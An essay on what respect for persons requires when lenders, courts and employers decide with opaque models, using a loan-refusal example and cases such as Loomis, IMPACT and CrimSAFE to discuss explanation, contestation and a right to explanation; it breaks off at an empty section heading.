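# Explaining and contesting decisions made by opaque models: what respect for persons requires

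## What is an opaque decision, and what can the person affected ask for?

Banks, employers, public agencies and courts use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job, a benefit or a prison sentence. Many of these models are opaque, meaning that neither the people who use them nor the people they affect can follow how the inputs lead to the output. The moral principle of respect for persons holds that people are agents with aims and reasons of their own, and that nobody may treat them merely as means. An organisation that makes an important decision about a person and cannot say why may be failing to respect that person. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether it is failing, and about what it would have to provide to show respect, partly because they use words like "explanation" for different things.

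In an invented case, Ana applies to a lender for a loan to replace the car she drives to work. She has a steady job, moved to a new flat last year, and finished paying off an older loan in the spring. The lender runs her application through a model and turns her down, writing in its notice only that her credit standing is insufficient. Ana is the affected person, the one the decision concerns. The lender is the decision-maker, the organisation that uses the model and is responsible for the result.

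### From past loans to a refusal

The lender wants to know whether Ana would repay, but nobody can observe that in advance. Decision-makers usually estimate the probability of repayment from features, which are recorded facts such as income, existing debts or age that tend to go with repayment (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026, *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*).

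The estimate comes from a model, which is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these using records of past loans whose outcomes they know. Typically, a computer starts with more or less arbitrary parameters, predicts the outcome of each past loan, measures how far the predictions are from what happened, and adjusts the parameters slightly to narrow the gap. It repeats this until further adjustments stop helping. If high debts end up counting against an applicant, it is because borrowers with high debts defaulted more often in the records, not because anyone wrote a rule to that effect.

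The German credit bureau SCHUFA names two methods of this family for its credit scoring, logistic regression and gradient tree boosting. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A patient reader can see what such a model does if it has only a handful of features. Gradient tree boosting builds a long series of small decision trees, each a short chain of yes-or-no questions about the features. Each new tree is fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. It is much harder to see what the model does when hundreds of trees contribute to one number and the effect of Ana's income depends on her debts and her address.

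Either way the output is a score, here an estimated probability of repayment. To turn the score into a decision, the lender needs a threshold. If *p* is the estimated probability and τ the threshold, the lender approves the loan when *p* > τ and refuses it otherwise. The model does not learn what τ should be. With a higher threshold the lender refuses more people who would have repaid, and with a lower one it lends to more people who will default. Freiesleben and colleagues call setting this risk an ethical decision that the decision-maker has to make and take responsibility for.

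So "insufficient credit standing" means that a score fell below a cutoff. Ana does not learn which features went into the score, how they combined, or who set the cutoff and why they set it there.

### Where the opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) traced opacity to deliberate secrecy, lack of technical expertise, and the complexity of machine learning. Distinguishing these sources matters because disclosure helps with only some of them.

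The simplest kind of opacity is secrecy. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Rost argues that any reviewer with statistical training could assess the tool if the company's trade-secret claims did not prevent it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the method when it considered COMPAS in *State v. Loomis*. It let judges keep using the scores, but required written warnings and said a score could not be the determining factor in a sentence.

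When a model is opaque because it is secret, disclosing it solves the problem, as long as the model is simple enough to read. SCHUFA's new score, which was reaching consumers by March 2026, partly illustrates this. It runs from 100 to 999, and SCHUFA describes it as a sum of points for twelve criteria that people can add up themselves. A person with no record of payment trouble, for example, gets 264 points for that alone. The old method drew on about 250 data points, according to PwC Legal. But a published score is of limited use to someone whose bank relies on a different one. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, only around a quarter of the companies that had used the bureau's older industry scores were using the new one in mid-2026.

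Decision-makers defend secrecy mainly on two grounds, and Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, are sceptical of both. One is that applicants who know the criteria will game them. Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure makes this a serious threat only if four conditions hold at once: the features are loose stand-ins for what the lender cares about, applicants can change them, changing them takes little money or effort, and the change raises the score without making the applicant any likelier to repay. If Ana learned that debts count against her and paid some off, she would be a better risk, so she would not be gaming the criteria.

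The other ground for secrecy is that competitors will copy the model and undercut the firm that paid for it. Cofone and Strandburg reply that a decision-maker often holds data that it gathered in the course of other business and that rivals cannot get, so the model may have cost little to build and be nearly impossible to copy. This is a stronger argument against blanket secrecy than against keeping the exact formula from rivals, and they accept that some protection may be warranted. They propose varying disclosure by audience. An auditor could see things that a competitor could not, and Ana may need something else.

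Now suppose the lender sends Ana the whole formula. Unless she has the training to read it, the model is as opaque to her as before. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) stresses this point of Burrell's, that opacity depends on the user as well as on the system. Disclosure is necessary here but does not suffice, because somebody also has to translate. (The EU's highest court has taken a similar view, holding, as the SAFE Finance Blog reports, that a complex formula is not a sufficient answer to a person who asks how a score came about.)

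Firms that use AI can lack expertise too, not only people like Ana. In the survey behind the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a third of the AI uses that firms reported were third-party systems. Of the firms that answered, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, according to Financial Institutions News. These figures are two years old and may have risen or fallen since, but they suggest that the employee who signs Ana's letter might be unable to tell her much, even if willing.

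Complexity is the source of opacity that disclosure cannot remove. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, describes a recruitment model that rejects an applicant based on a combination of many features, including work experience, grades and age. Such models can have millions of interacting parameters. Even if nothing is hidden and a computer can repeat every arithmetic step exactly, nobody, including the designers, has an account of the calculation that is both accurate and short enough for a person to grasp. The designers may also be unable to say why training led to this model rather than another. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this problem learning opacity, and it persists even when researchers have full access to the learning mechanism.

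A model's complexity excuses the lender less than it seems to, because the lender chose the model, and Cofone and Strandburg note that a more readable one often performs only slightly worse. Even if nobody can read the model, the lender can reveal what outcome the developers trained it to predict, which records they used, and how often it makes mistakes about which groups of people.

### Four things Ana can ask for

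Ana writes back to the lender. What she should ask for depends on what she wants to do with the answer, and "Why?" can mean several different requests. *Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) distinguishes explanation from justification. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes justification from recourse and contestation, which a person might also want.

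An explanation is an account of how or why the decision came about. Suppose the lender tells Ana that her score was low mainly because her debts are high relative to her income, and suppose this accurately describes what the model computed. Ana now knows the main reason for her low score, but she still doesn't know whether that ratio should carry so much weight, what she could do about it, or whether the lender has her debts right.

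A justification gives reasons that make a decision, or the use of a model, acceptable. In Diakopoulos's example, a refusal much like Ana's, the explanation is that the applicant's debt-to-income ratio is above a threshold, and the justification is that lending above it would breach the bank's responsible-lending policy and load the applicant with unaffordable debt. Huang and Grote reserve the word for something broader, the argument for using the model at all on the whole population of applicants. That argument rests on the model's overall track record and on moral considerations such as fairness, and developers and decision-makers are responsible for making it, with the help of experts. In either sense, the justification can be good and the decision about Ana still wrong. If the model is right about 95 applicants in 100, Ana cannot learn from that figure whether she is one of the five it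 gets wrong.

Recourse means changing one's circumstances to get a better decision next time. The lender might tell Ana to reduce her debts by a certain amount and apply again. That advice is helpful if the refusal was sound, and Huang and Grote observe that recourse assumes it was. But the lender's file still lists the loan that Ana paid off in the spring, so the lender is advising her to repay a debt she no longer has. Recourse can also fail when the decision was correct and the explanation true. For example, applicants can't act on an explanation that they would have got the loan if they were ten years older.

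Ana needs contestation, which means challenging a past decision to have it reviewed, corrected or revoked. Huang and Grote discuss a similar applicant, Aisha, whom a bank refuses a mortgage because of a debt-to-income ratio that may be based on outdated records. If the bank told her that a ratio below a certain figure would have got her the mortgage, she could calculate her ratio and spot the mistake. But many such statements are true of any one refusal, and nothing ensures that she receives the one that would reveal the mistake. Huang and Grote conclude that it would be much simpler for the bank to show applicants the data it holds and ask whether the data are correct. Aisha also shouldn't have to prove her whole case at the outset. They define a decision as contestable if she has enough information to show a serious possibility of error and so start a review, though overturning the decision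 may take more.

A lender also has more reason to offer Ana recourse than to help her contest a decision. It loses nothing by telling her how to become a better customer, but it may well prefer that she not find its mistakes.

The complexity of the model therefore hardly matters for Ana's actual complaint. She could win even if no one understood the model, and she could lose against a simple model if its owner withheld her file. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) supports this with its classification of obstructed challenges, in which lack of access to evidence accounts for 74% and opacity for only 7%. These shares describe observed cases, though, and opacity could be what stops other people from ever starting a challenge. Some complaints do depend on how the model works. If Ana suspected that her ethnic origin had counted against her, perhaps through her address, showing that the data in her file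 were correct would not settle the matter.

Real people make all four requests. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, reviews complaints that German consumer advice centres received between March and May 2026 about a score that its makers call completely transparent. One consumer objected that it was impossible to see which factors had changed the score (an explanation) or how to improve it (recourse). Another asked what a flat had to do with finances, which is a demand for justification that a list of twelve criteria does not meet. A third wanted to correct the recorded age of a home address, and reported that SCHUFA would do so only if the consumer paid for an official certificate. vzbv drew on especially striking cases, so they don't show how common such problems are.

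### Did a model decide, or a person?

The story so far assumes that the model's output settled the matter, but a loan officer may have looked at the score before signing the refusal. Huang and Grote limit their account to full automation because cases involving an officer are harder. The officer may misuse a sound score or use discretion to make up for a bad one. An explanation of the score would then cover only part of the decision, and Ana would also need to know how the officer reasoned.

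Financial Institutions News reports that 55% of the AI uses in the 2024 British survey of financial firms involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Another 24% were semi-autonomous, with a human involved in critical or ambiguous decisions. The survey covered all kinds of AI uses, most of which firms rated as low in importance, so we cannot tell from it how many loans are refused without anyone reading the application.

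Even when an officer signs a decision, the model may in effect have made it, because some officers follow the score every time. vzbv notes that EU law already treats a score as an automated decision in its own right when it is decisive for whether someone gets a contract. Ana cannot tell from her notice which of these things happened, so she has to find out whether anyone had reasons for the decision before she can ask for them.

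## What does respect for persons require of those who decide about others?

The rule against treating people merely as means comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that we must always also treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, as an end. The rule allows Ana's lender to use its borrowers as a means of earning interest, just as they use the lender to get cars and homes, but it forbids treating borrowers as nothing more than sources of interest. In *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse?*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) say that treating people as ends involves taking seriously their ability to make sense of the world, decide what matters to them, and act on their own understanding.

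The philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished appraisal respect from recognition respect in *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977). *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* (Seymour, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2022) summarises appraisal respect as an assessment of someone against a standard of excellence, such as their skill or accomplishments. This is closer to admiration, which is often what "respect" means in everyday speech. Recognition respect means taking some fact into account in how one behaves. When the fact is that someone is a person, everyone has a claim to recognition respect, whatever their record. So the lender may think Ana a poor risk without failing to respect her as a person, but it must take into account that she has plans of her own when it decides about her.

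This still doesn't tell a decision-maker what to do. One influential attempt to turn respect into a procedure is the Belmont Report (1979), in which a US national commission set out principles for research on human subjects. The commission had in mind abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, whose researchers left poor black men without effective treatment in order to keep the study going. It held that respect for persons combines two convictions: that we should treat individuals as autonomous agents, and that people with diminished autonomy are entitled to protection. In practice this mostly means informed consent, which has three elements:

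- **Information.** Researchers tell people about the procedure, its purpose, its risks and the alternatives, and that they may withdraw at any time.
- **Comprehension.** Researchers adapt what they say to the person's capacities and make sure that the person has understood it.
- **Voluntariness.** The person agrees without coercion or undue influence.

### Why consent is the wrong model

Suppose Ana had ticked a box on the lender's application form agreeing to automated scoring. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) gives several reasons to doubt that this kind of consent makes a decision legitimate. People often don't know when an organisation is using such a system or how it works, so their consent isn't informed. Better disclosure might fix that, but it wouldn't make the consent voluntary when only one provider offers something a person can't reasonably be expected to go without.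 People with the fewest alternatives are the least able to refuse, so if legitimacy depended on consent, poor and marginalised people would be the most likely to face illegitimate systems.

A more basic problem is that the affected person's consent can't be what makes decisions such as sentencing and lending acceptable. A research subject can withdraw because nobody has a right to their participation, but courts couldn't function if defendants could withdraw from sentencing. Nor does a lender need an applicant's permission to refuse a loan.

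The Belmont commission recognised that consent has limits. It concluded that respect for prisoners supports both letting them volunteer for research and protecting them from conditions that may pressure them into it. One part of its account still applies to people who cannot refuse, such as defendants. The commission considered it disrespectful to withhold information that someone needs to make a considered judgement, unless there is a compelling reason.

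Philosophers who want to keep the link between respect and agreement usually ask what people could agree to rather than what they did agree to. Derek Parfit, for example, read Kant's formula as saying that it is wrong to treat people in ways they could not rationally consent to. This version can apply to courts and lenders because it doesn't require actual consent.

### How Eric Loomis could be wronged but not harmed

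*Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2020) applies the idea to *Loomis*, the Wisconsin case about the COMPAS risk score. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to crimes related to a drive-by shooting. The trial judge ordered a background report, which included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge referred to the scores at sentencing and gave Loomis a sentence in the maximum range, even though Northpointe, which made COMPAS, warned against using it for sentencing.

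Loomis seems to have a legitimate complaint, though it's hard to say what he lost. He might well have received the same sentence without the scores. He wasn't a victim of racial discrimination either, since he is white and the tool appears to disadvantage black defendants. Rubel and colleagues explain his complaint in terms of autonomy, which they understand as the ability to develop one's own sense of what matters and to make important decisions accordingly. We can fail to respect someone's autonomy without making them worse off. For example, the philosopher Thomas Hill, whom they cite, argued that even a kind lie can be an affront, because it prevents the person lied to from understanding their own situation.

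Part of Loomis's complaint is surely about harm, because the judge exposed him to the risk of a longer sentence based on a bad score. But that risk doesn't explain why he would still have a complaint if someone later proved that the score had made no difference.

### What could a person reasonably endorse?

Rubel and colleagues judge whether a system respects people by asking whether those subject to it could reasonably endorse it. Under the 2021 version of their test, an action is permissible only if it fits principles that everyone subject to it could reasonably endorse. People can endorse a principle because it matches their own values or because it is a fair term of cooperation with others. A bad teacher may therefore hate being fired and still have no reasonable objection to a system that identifies bad teachers.

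Rubel and colleagues' main example is IMPACT, which the public schools of Washington, DC used to score teachers. The city fired roughly the bottom 2% in 2010 and the bottom 5% in 2011. A large part of the score came from a "value-added" measure, an estimate of how much each teacher had contributed to their pupils' results on annual tests. They think teachers could not reasonably endorse being judged this way, for three connected reasons.

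Teachers can accept being evaluated on how well they teach, but the scores measured this unreliably. The American Statistical Association warned that studies of such measures attribute only about 1% to 14% of the variation in test scores to teachers, and that the resulting rankings are unstable. A value-added measure is meant to separate the teacher's contribution from everything else, so the small percentage doesn't discredit it by itself. But a small contribution is hard to separate out, and the large standard errors suggest that the measure often failed to do it.

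Two teachers' pupils might do equally badly, one class because its teacher set the wrong work and the other because its classroom has no air conditioning. Even a perfectly reliable measure of learning would give both teachers a low score, but only the first deserves it, because she is responsible for the poor results. In Washington, the main confounding factor was poverty. In the city's poorest ward, 88% of pupils came from low-income families, compared with nearly a quarter in the richest, and IMPACT rated fewer teachers in the poorest ward as high performing.

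Teachers might have accepted the same scores, flaws included, if the schools had sent them privately as feedback. They have much more reason to object when a score can end a career. Alyson Perschke, a fourth-grade teacher, did so well in classroom observations that her evaluators asked to film her as an example to others. That same year, her value-added score pulled her overall rating down to average.

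The 2021 version adds a fourth consideration, relative burden. People have a further objection if a system burdens a group arbitrarily or adds to the group's existing disadvantage. IMPACT may have done this to minority teachers, who tended to work in the city's poorest wards.

COMPAS doesn't do well on the test either. Researchers associated with Northpointe found it accurate in about 68% of cases. Its questionnaire asks how old defendants were when their parents separated, and whether a parent or sibling was ever arrested. The answers may help predict crime, but defendants aren't responsible for these events. The stakes are also high, because prison is the harshest punishment Wisconsin has. Rubel and colleagues think Loomis could more plausibly have endorsed COMPAS for its intended uses, such as deciding which treatment or supervision an offender needs. So the same model can pass the test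 in one use and fail it in another.

The test's result depends heavily on how "reasonably" is interpreted. The test sets no threshold for reliability, and whether an objection is reasonable depends on the alternatives. Rubel and colleagues acknowledge that IMPACT left less room for favouritism, which could plausibly have benefited pupils. If the only alternative were head teachers firing whomever they disliked, teachers might do better to endorse IMPACT. The case against it is strongest if the city could have used something better, such as the classroom observations it was already making.

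Some features of a system are hard to accept whatever the alternative. Houston's schools used a similar value-added score and refused to correct mistakes in it, explaining that a correction would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district and could change every other teacher's score. Similarly, Ana could reasonably endorse a fallible model that counts debts against applicants, since lenders have to predict repayment somehow and she has some control over what she borrows, but not a system in which the lender keeps counting a loan she has repaid and gives her no way to correct the mistake.

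### Knowing where one stands

Rubel and colleagues argue that even when a system passes this test, the people it affects have a claim to information, based on two aspects of agency. Practical agency is the ability to act on one's values. Loomis needed to know how COMPAS had scored him to decide whether to appeal, and on what grounds. Other writers call a similar idea informed self-advocacy. Cognitive agency is the ability to understand the important facts of one's own life. A prison sentence is one of these, so Loomis had a claim to understand the basis of his, even if the information could not have helped his case.

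The Wisconsin Supreme Court thought Loomis had enough information about his COMPAS scores. It said that Northpointe's guide explained what information went into them, and that he could check most of it because it was either fixed, like his criminal history, or came from his own answers to the questionnaire. Nobody had validated COMPAS in Wisconsin, but the court thought the written warnings it required addressed that problem.

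The court treated access to the inputs as access to the evidence against Loomis. That reasonably addresses the worry that the file contained mistakes, but not the worry that the tool weighed correct information badly, because he could not see how it combined his answers. Rubel and colleagues conclude that his claim plausibly extends to proprietary information and to audits of the tool.

A claim like this has limits. Judges can't fully explain how they reached their decisions, and nobody thinks this alone makes their sentences disrespectful. In *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, Rubel, Castro and Pham say that people don't have a right to all the information that is important for understanding their lives, only a defeasible claim to it, which stronger reasons can override.

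In some cases there is little reason not to explain a decision. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to move into her flat after an accident left him unable to speak, walk or look after himself. The building's manager had him screened with CrimSAFE, an automated tool that reports whether someone has a disqualifying criminal record but not what is in it. It reported that Mikhail had one, and the manager turned him away. Mikhail had never been convicted of a crime. Arroyo couldn't contest the accusation because neither she nor the manager knew what it was. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas lost a job at the Red Cross when a screening company confused her with a woman of the same name in Illinois, but she at least knew that she had to disprove a drug charge.

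### Hiding behind a model

Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) argue in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* that AI systems can neither respect nor disrespect anyone, because they aren't moral agents, and that the duties of respect fall on the people who design and use them. On this view, CrimSAFE didn't literally disrespect Mikhail Arroyo. The duties in his case fall at least partly on the manager, who had the authority to let him in and adopted the tool's conclusion without knowing the reasons for it.

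Rubel and colleagues call a related manoeuvre agency laundering. They imagine a business owner who wants to replace her older, better-paid employees with contractors. She hires a consultant who she knows will recommend this, follows the recommendation, and points to the consultant's report when people complain. Whether or not the layoffs are justified, she has disguised her own part in them. In general, someone launders their agency when they

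1. have the power and the authority to make a decision,
2. hand practical control of it to some other person or process,
3. present the conclusions as having morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability, and
4. thereby obscure their own power and authority over it.

Rubel and colleagues argue that Houston's school district meets all four conditions. The district had authority over firing, and it aimed to remove 85% of the teachers whom the scores rated ineffective. By deferring to the scores and repeatedly praising their rigour and complexity, it drew attention away from its own choice to fire people over things they weren't responsible for.

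Models are particularly useful for laundering agency. Rubel and colleagues note that bureaucracies and committees can launder it too, but people tend to trust mathematical models too much and may be reluctant to criticise something they don't understand. Ana's letter is a mild example. "Insufficient credit standing" sounds like a fact about Ana, but it also reflects the threshold the lender chose.

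Loomis's own judge is a less clear case. He referred to the scores, but he also explained the relevance of other charges and Loomis's history under supervision. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because these independent factors supported it, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In one passage, the Wisconsin court wrote that the trial court gave the risk assessment "little or no weight". It also barred judges in future cases from using the scores to determine whether to imprison someone or for how long. Rubel and colleagues think these limits make laundering harder, because the sentence remains wholly the trial court's responsibility.

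I agree only in part, because a judge who has let the score decide can still list other factors afterwards, and no one could tell from the ruling. Tech Policy Press' *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* makes a similar point about hiring, where having a human who can only approve a system's output is evidence of a process but not of accountability.

### Giving a case proper consideration

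A decision-maker can take full responsibility for a decision after giving hardly any thought to the person it affects. Behrends, Basl and Grant (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they judge, and that using an automated system sometimes violates these duties. Some of the duties are epistemic and concern how decision-makers handle evidence. *What we owe to decision-subjects* discusses accuracy, ignoring available evidence, and relying on morally inadmissible evidence. Other duties are practical and concern how decision-makers get from the evidence to a decision.

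This gives Ana a more precise complaint than that the model is opaque. The lender ignored available evidence that she had repaid her old loan. If her address served as a proxy for her ethnic origin, the lender also relied on evidence it should not have used. Opacity makes both failures harder for Ana and the lender to detect. If the lender can't tell what its model responds to, it can't be sure that it has given her the consideration it owes her.

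Duties of consideration apply to everyone who makes decisions. A loan officer who refuses to look at Ana's proof of repayment violates them even without using a model. Framing the requirement this way also helps answer the objection that it is a double standard to demand transparency from models when human minds are opaque too. Behrends and colleagues say that a violation is a weighty consideration against using an opaque system, but they don't conclude that using one is always wrong. Other considerations could presumably outweigh it.

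### Must a human being decide?

Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, even if a model would always reach the same conclusions as human experts, without bias. On Susienka's view, when a court sends someone to prison for life, or an insurer denies them a life-saving treatment, they deserve a decision from a person who appreciates what it means for their particular life, endorses the judgement as their own and bears its moral weight. Susienka argues that this is a form of recognition respect, in Darwall's sense, which a model can't give and which is also missing when an official merely reports the model's output.

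The argument relies on relationships as well as stakes. Judges have duties to defendants, and doctors to patients, because of their roles. Susienka also thinks that handing over these decisions damages the people who hand them over. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence in person has a chance to ask whether the law should be so harsh, and a society that automates sentencing loses some of those chances.

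The natural reply is that a more accurate model also serves people. Suppose that judges wrongly jail ten defendants in a hundred and a model would wrongly jail five. It would be odd to tell the other five that respect for them required the method that wrongly jailed them. If decision-makers owe people accuracy as part of giving them due consideration, then respect itself is a reason to use the model, and the reply doesn't have to appeal to efficiency or overall welfare.

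In Revealing Reality's (2025) study of attitudes to automated recruitment, participants wanted human oversight and thought people have common sense that automated systems lack. But some initially thought automation could be fairer, because they believed personal bias distorts human decisions. Susienka accepts that someone who has suffered biased treatment might prefer an AI judge, and that a society might decide automation is its best option overall, as long as it recognises what it is giving up.

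If Susienka's argument succeeds, it establishes a loss, but not that avoiding the loss is always worth the additional mistakes. I think the argument is strongest where accuracy is hardest to define. We can eventually check whether borrowers repay and, less well, whether people released from prison are arrested again. But no later event shows whether five years was the right sentence. Even if a model predicted reoffending better than any judge, somebody would still have to decide what an offender deserves and be accountable for that decision.

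A judge could in principle consult an accurate model and still bear the weight of the decision. Susienka doubts that this would happen often, because people who supervise such systems are under pressure to go along with them. She quotes Karen Yeung's warning that they may become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control. How well human reviewers perform is an empirical question, but there is also a conceptual problem, since a human decision doesn't guarantee recognition. A judge who decides forty cases in a morning may bear no more moral weight than an official reading out a score. A human decision is therefore at most necessary, and not sufficient, for the respect that Susienka has in mind.

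For everyday decisions, AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) offers a more modest standard. If a camera films a driver going through a red light, a simple description of what happened is explanation enough. If a computer handles applications for fishing licences, the stakes are too low to insist on more. Automation is acceptable in such cases if people can appeal to a human reasonably soon and reasonably nearby. The stakes of Ana's loan fall between those of a fishing licence and a prison sentence. She needs the car to get to work, but the lender isn't her doctor or her judge, and whether she would repay is something a model can get right. It seems hard to argue that the lender wronged her just by letting a model make the initial decision, but it is much easier to argue that she should be able to reach a person who will look at her evidence and can change the result.

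### Judging people by statistics

Susienka also objects, as many people do, that a model would judge her by her zip code, her parents' actions and the statistics for people who resemble her in certain respects. She says that she deserves a judgement about her own case, and that we can learn nothing about any individual from probability. Rubel and colleagues have a similar worry about what they call herding, which is lumping people together instead of treating each as separate. Loomis argued that the court had violated his right to an individualised sentence by sentencing him as a member of a high-risk group. The Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed that a sentence based on the risk score alone would violate that right, but found that his sentence was not based on the score alone.

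Taken literally, the complaint also applies to human judgement, which generalises too. An experienced loan officer who trusts an applicant with a steady job is relying on how other people with steady jobs have behaved, and a doctor's prognosis relies on other patients. If probabilities gave no information about individuals, lenders would have no reason to choose one applicant over another. Rubel and colleagues accept that algorithmic systems work by generalising and don't think this is always wrong. A decision made with a model that uses a hundred facts about Ana may, in one sense, be more individual than one made by an officer with three rules of thumb.

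The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson has a more defensible version of the idea. On his account, treating people as individuals requires giving reasonable weight to evidence of how they have used their autonomy to shape their own lives, where that evidence is available and relevant, and not treating their future choices as if they weren't theirs to make. It doesn't require avoiding generalisations. Laitinen and Sahlgren also ask whether predictions from past, group-level data can be sensitive to people's autonomy in this way. The answer probably depends on which features are used, since Ana's past repayments reflect her own choices and her neighbours' defaults do not.

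This version also explains why some cases seem much worse than others. Tennessee rated Teresa Wagner, a physical education teacher, partly on her school's results in tests of subjects she didn't teach. When those results fell sharply, she lost her bonus, although observers still rated her lessons as excellent. The state had good evidence of what she had done, but gave more weight to a group average. COMPAS's questions about a defendant's parents are objectionable for a similar reason, especially when the result affects a punishment.

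Philosophers disagree about how personal this attention has to be. Kantian respect is rather impersonal, since everyone has a claim to it for the same reason. Seymour and colleagues describe how feminist philosophers such as Robin Dillon have criticised it for ignoring how people differ, and have argued that respect includes responding to people's particular needs. On that view, the lender should perhaps care that Ana needs the car for work. On Eidelson's view, the lender need only give proper weight to what she has done, including the loan she paid off in the spring.

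## Does respect for persons give people a right to an explanation?

Even if the lender owes Ana proper consideration of what she has done, she can't tell whether she got it, because a careful lender and a careless one could send the same letter. A right to an explanation would let her demand an account of the decision. Rubel and colleagues argue only that people have a defeasible claim to such information. A right is harder to override, so it needs a stronger argument.

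Kate Vredenburgh makes the most developed argument for a right to an explanation. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) opens with Josef K. of Kafka's *The Trial*. The authorities arrest and later execute him without ever telling him the charge. Because he doesn't know the rules, he can't obey them or show that he did. Vredenburgh applies her argument to opaque models, such as the one behind Washington's IMPACT scores, and to bureaucracies, which can be just as hard to understand.

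### From an interest to a right

Vredenburgh borrows an account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who treats them as limits on the discretion of individuals and institutions. Such limits burden decision-makers and sometimes other people too, so a limit amounts to a right only if it meets three conditions:

- **Weight.** It protects an interest that matters a great deal, that many people share, and that something threatens.
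- **Necessity.** It protects this interest better than the alternatives would.
- **Tolerable cost.** Nobody, including those who bear the burden, could reasonably reject it.

Vredenburgh argues from people's interests and doesn't explicitly appeal to respect. But requiring rules that nobody could reasonably reject is much like requiring rules that everyone could reasonably endorse, which is how Rubel and colleagues test whether a system respects the people subject to it.

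She calls the interest informed self-advocacy, and it consists of three abilities. Representation means having one's say about what the rules should be. A lender's customers can't claim an equal say over its rules, as citizens can over public ones, but the lender should still take into account their interests, which they usually know best. Agency means being able to learn what the rules reward and plan one's life accordingly, often over years. Accountability means being able to get mistakes and unfair treatment put right. Planning depends partly on accountability. If Ana can't get lenders to notice that she has paid off a loan, she has less reason to pay off the next one early.

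These abilities matter most in hierarchies that people cannot leave, since leaving would be a remedy. The people at the top set the rules and decide how to apply them, but they often don't know how the rules affect everyone else, and everyone else may not know what the rules are. Vredenburgh counts an institution as non-voluntary if it unavoidably coerces or manipulates people, or if it distributes goods that matter so much to justice that people can't be expected to go without them. She argues that such an institution is legitimate only if people can follow its rules and correct its mistakes. Most of us already believe this about punishment, which is unfair if the offender had no chance to obey the law.

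Ana's lender is a borderline case. She could try another lender, and Vredenburgh accepts that personalised explanations matter less where lenders use many different scoring models. But Ana can't easily do without credit, and if most lenders buy their scores from the same bureau, switching lenders won't help her.

### What the lender would have to explain

Vredenburgh concludes that decision-makers owe people two kinds of explanation. One is a rule-based normative explanation, which states the rule behind a decision and the main reasons for having or applying it. This is a modest form of justification because it doesn't have to satisfy everyone, but it gives people reasons they can dispute. In Vredenburgh's example, a US regulator asks the public whether internet providers should have to treat all data equally. Most people couldn't give a useful answer without some account of why the rule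 might be a good idea.

A rule-based causal explanation tells people what they generally have to do to satisfy a rule. The lender might tell Ana, for example, that it refuses applicants whose debts are high relative to their income because such borrowers default more often, and that people who clear their short-term debts before borrowing again usually manage better. This explains what tends to make borrowers repay, but not how the model calculated Ana's score. The right that Vredenburgh defends is therefore more modest than its name suggests, and a lender could satisfy much of it by giving all applicants the same general information.

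Vredenburgh argues that evidence of a mistake isn't enough, because people need to know why an employer uses a criterion to see what is wrong with it. Vredenburgh gives the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, complained to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that the tests were discriminatory. Vredenburgh points out that most people don't have a lawyer for a father. If they learn that an employer rejected them because of their credit score, they probably won't know that employers use these scores to judge trustworthiness, or that the scores are a doubtful guide to it.

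However, the case fits poorly with the necessity premise. Behm, unlike other rejected applicants, had expert help, and with that help a single piece of evidence was enough to start a complaint. His story supports a right to an advocate at least as well as a right to an explanation.

Vredenburgh defends both because explanations tailored to each person would be too expensive. An accurate explanation of a complex model may be too difficult for most people to use, and a simple one may be too inaccurate to help them. She argues that decision-makers instead owe people a high-level description of the rules, together with free experts who can help them use it. She thinks the description is affordable, since an organisation can make its decisions with a complex model and explain them with a simpler one, and since many laws already require reasons. The experts would resemble welfare caseworkers. When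 Indiana automated its welfare system, a state senator complained that people who received a notice of "failure to cooperate" no longer had anyone to call to find out which form or signature was missing.

A high-level description can be enough to expose a mistake. The Australian government's Robodebt system looked for people who had received too much in benefits, and it assumed that they earned their yearly income evenly across the year, so it sent false debt notices to people with seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could work out what had gone wrong without an explanation of their own case, because the rule itself was bad. Ana's lender may instead have applied a good rule to a debt that no longer exists, in which case a description of the rule helps her only if she can also see her file.

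The requirement also varies with the stakes. Vredenburgh thinks nobody has a right to an explanation of a trivial decision. An institution that imposes serious harms, or distributes things people are entitled to, may not use a procedure so opaque that people can't learn how to follow its rules. Where people compete for benefits, more abstract explanations are enough, as long as they put everyone in an equally good position.

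### Other grounds for the right

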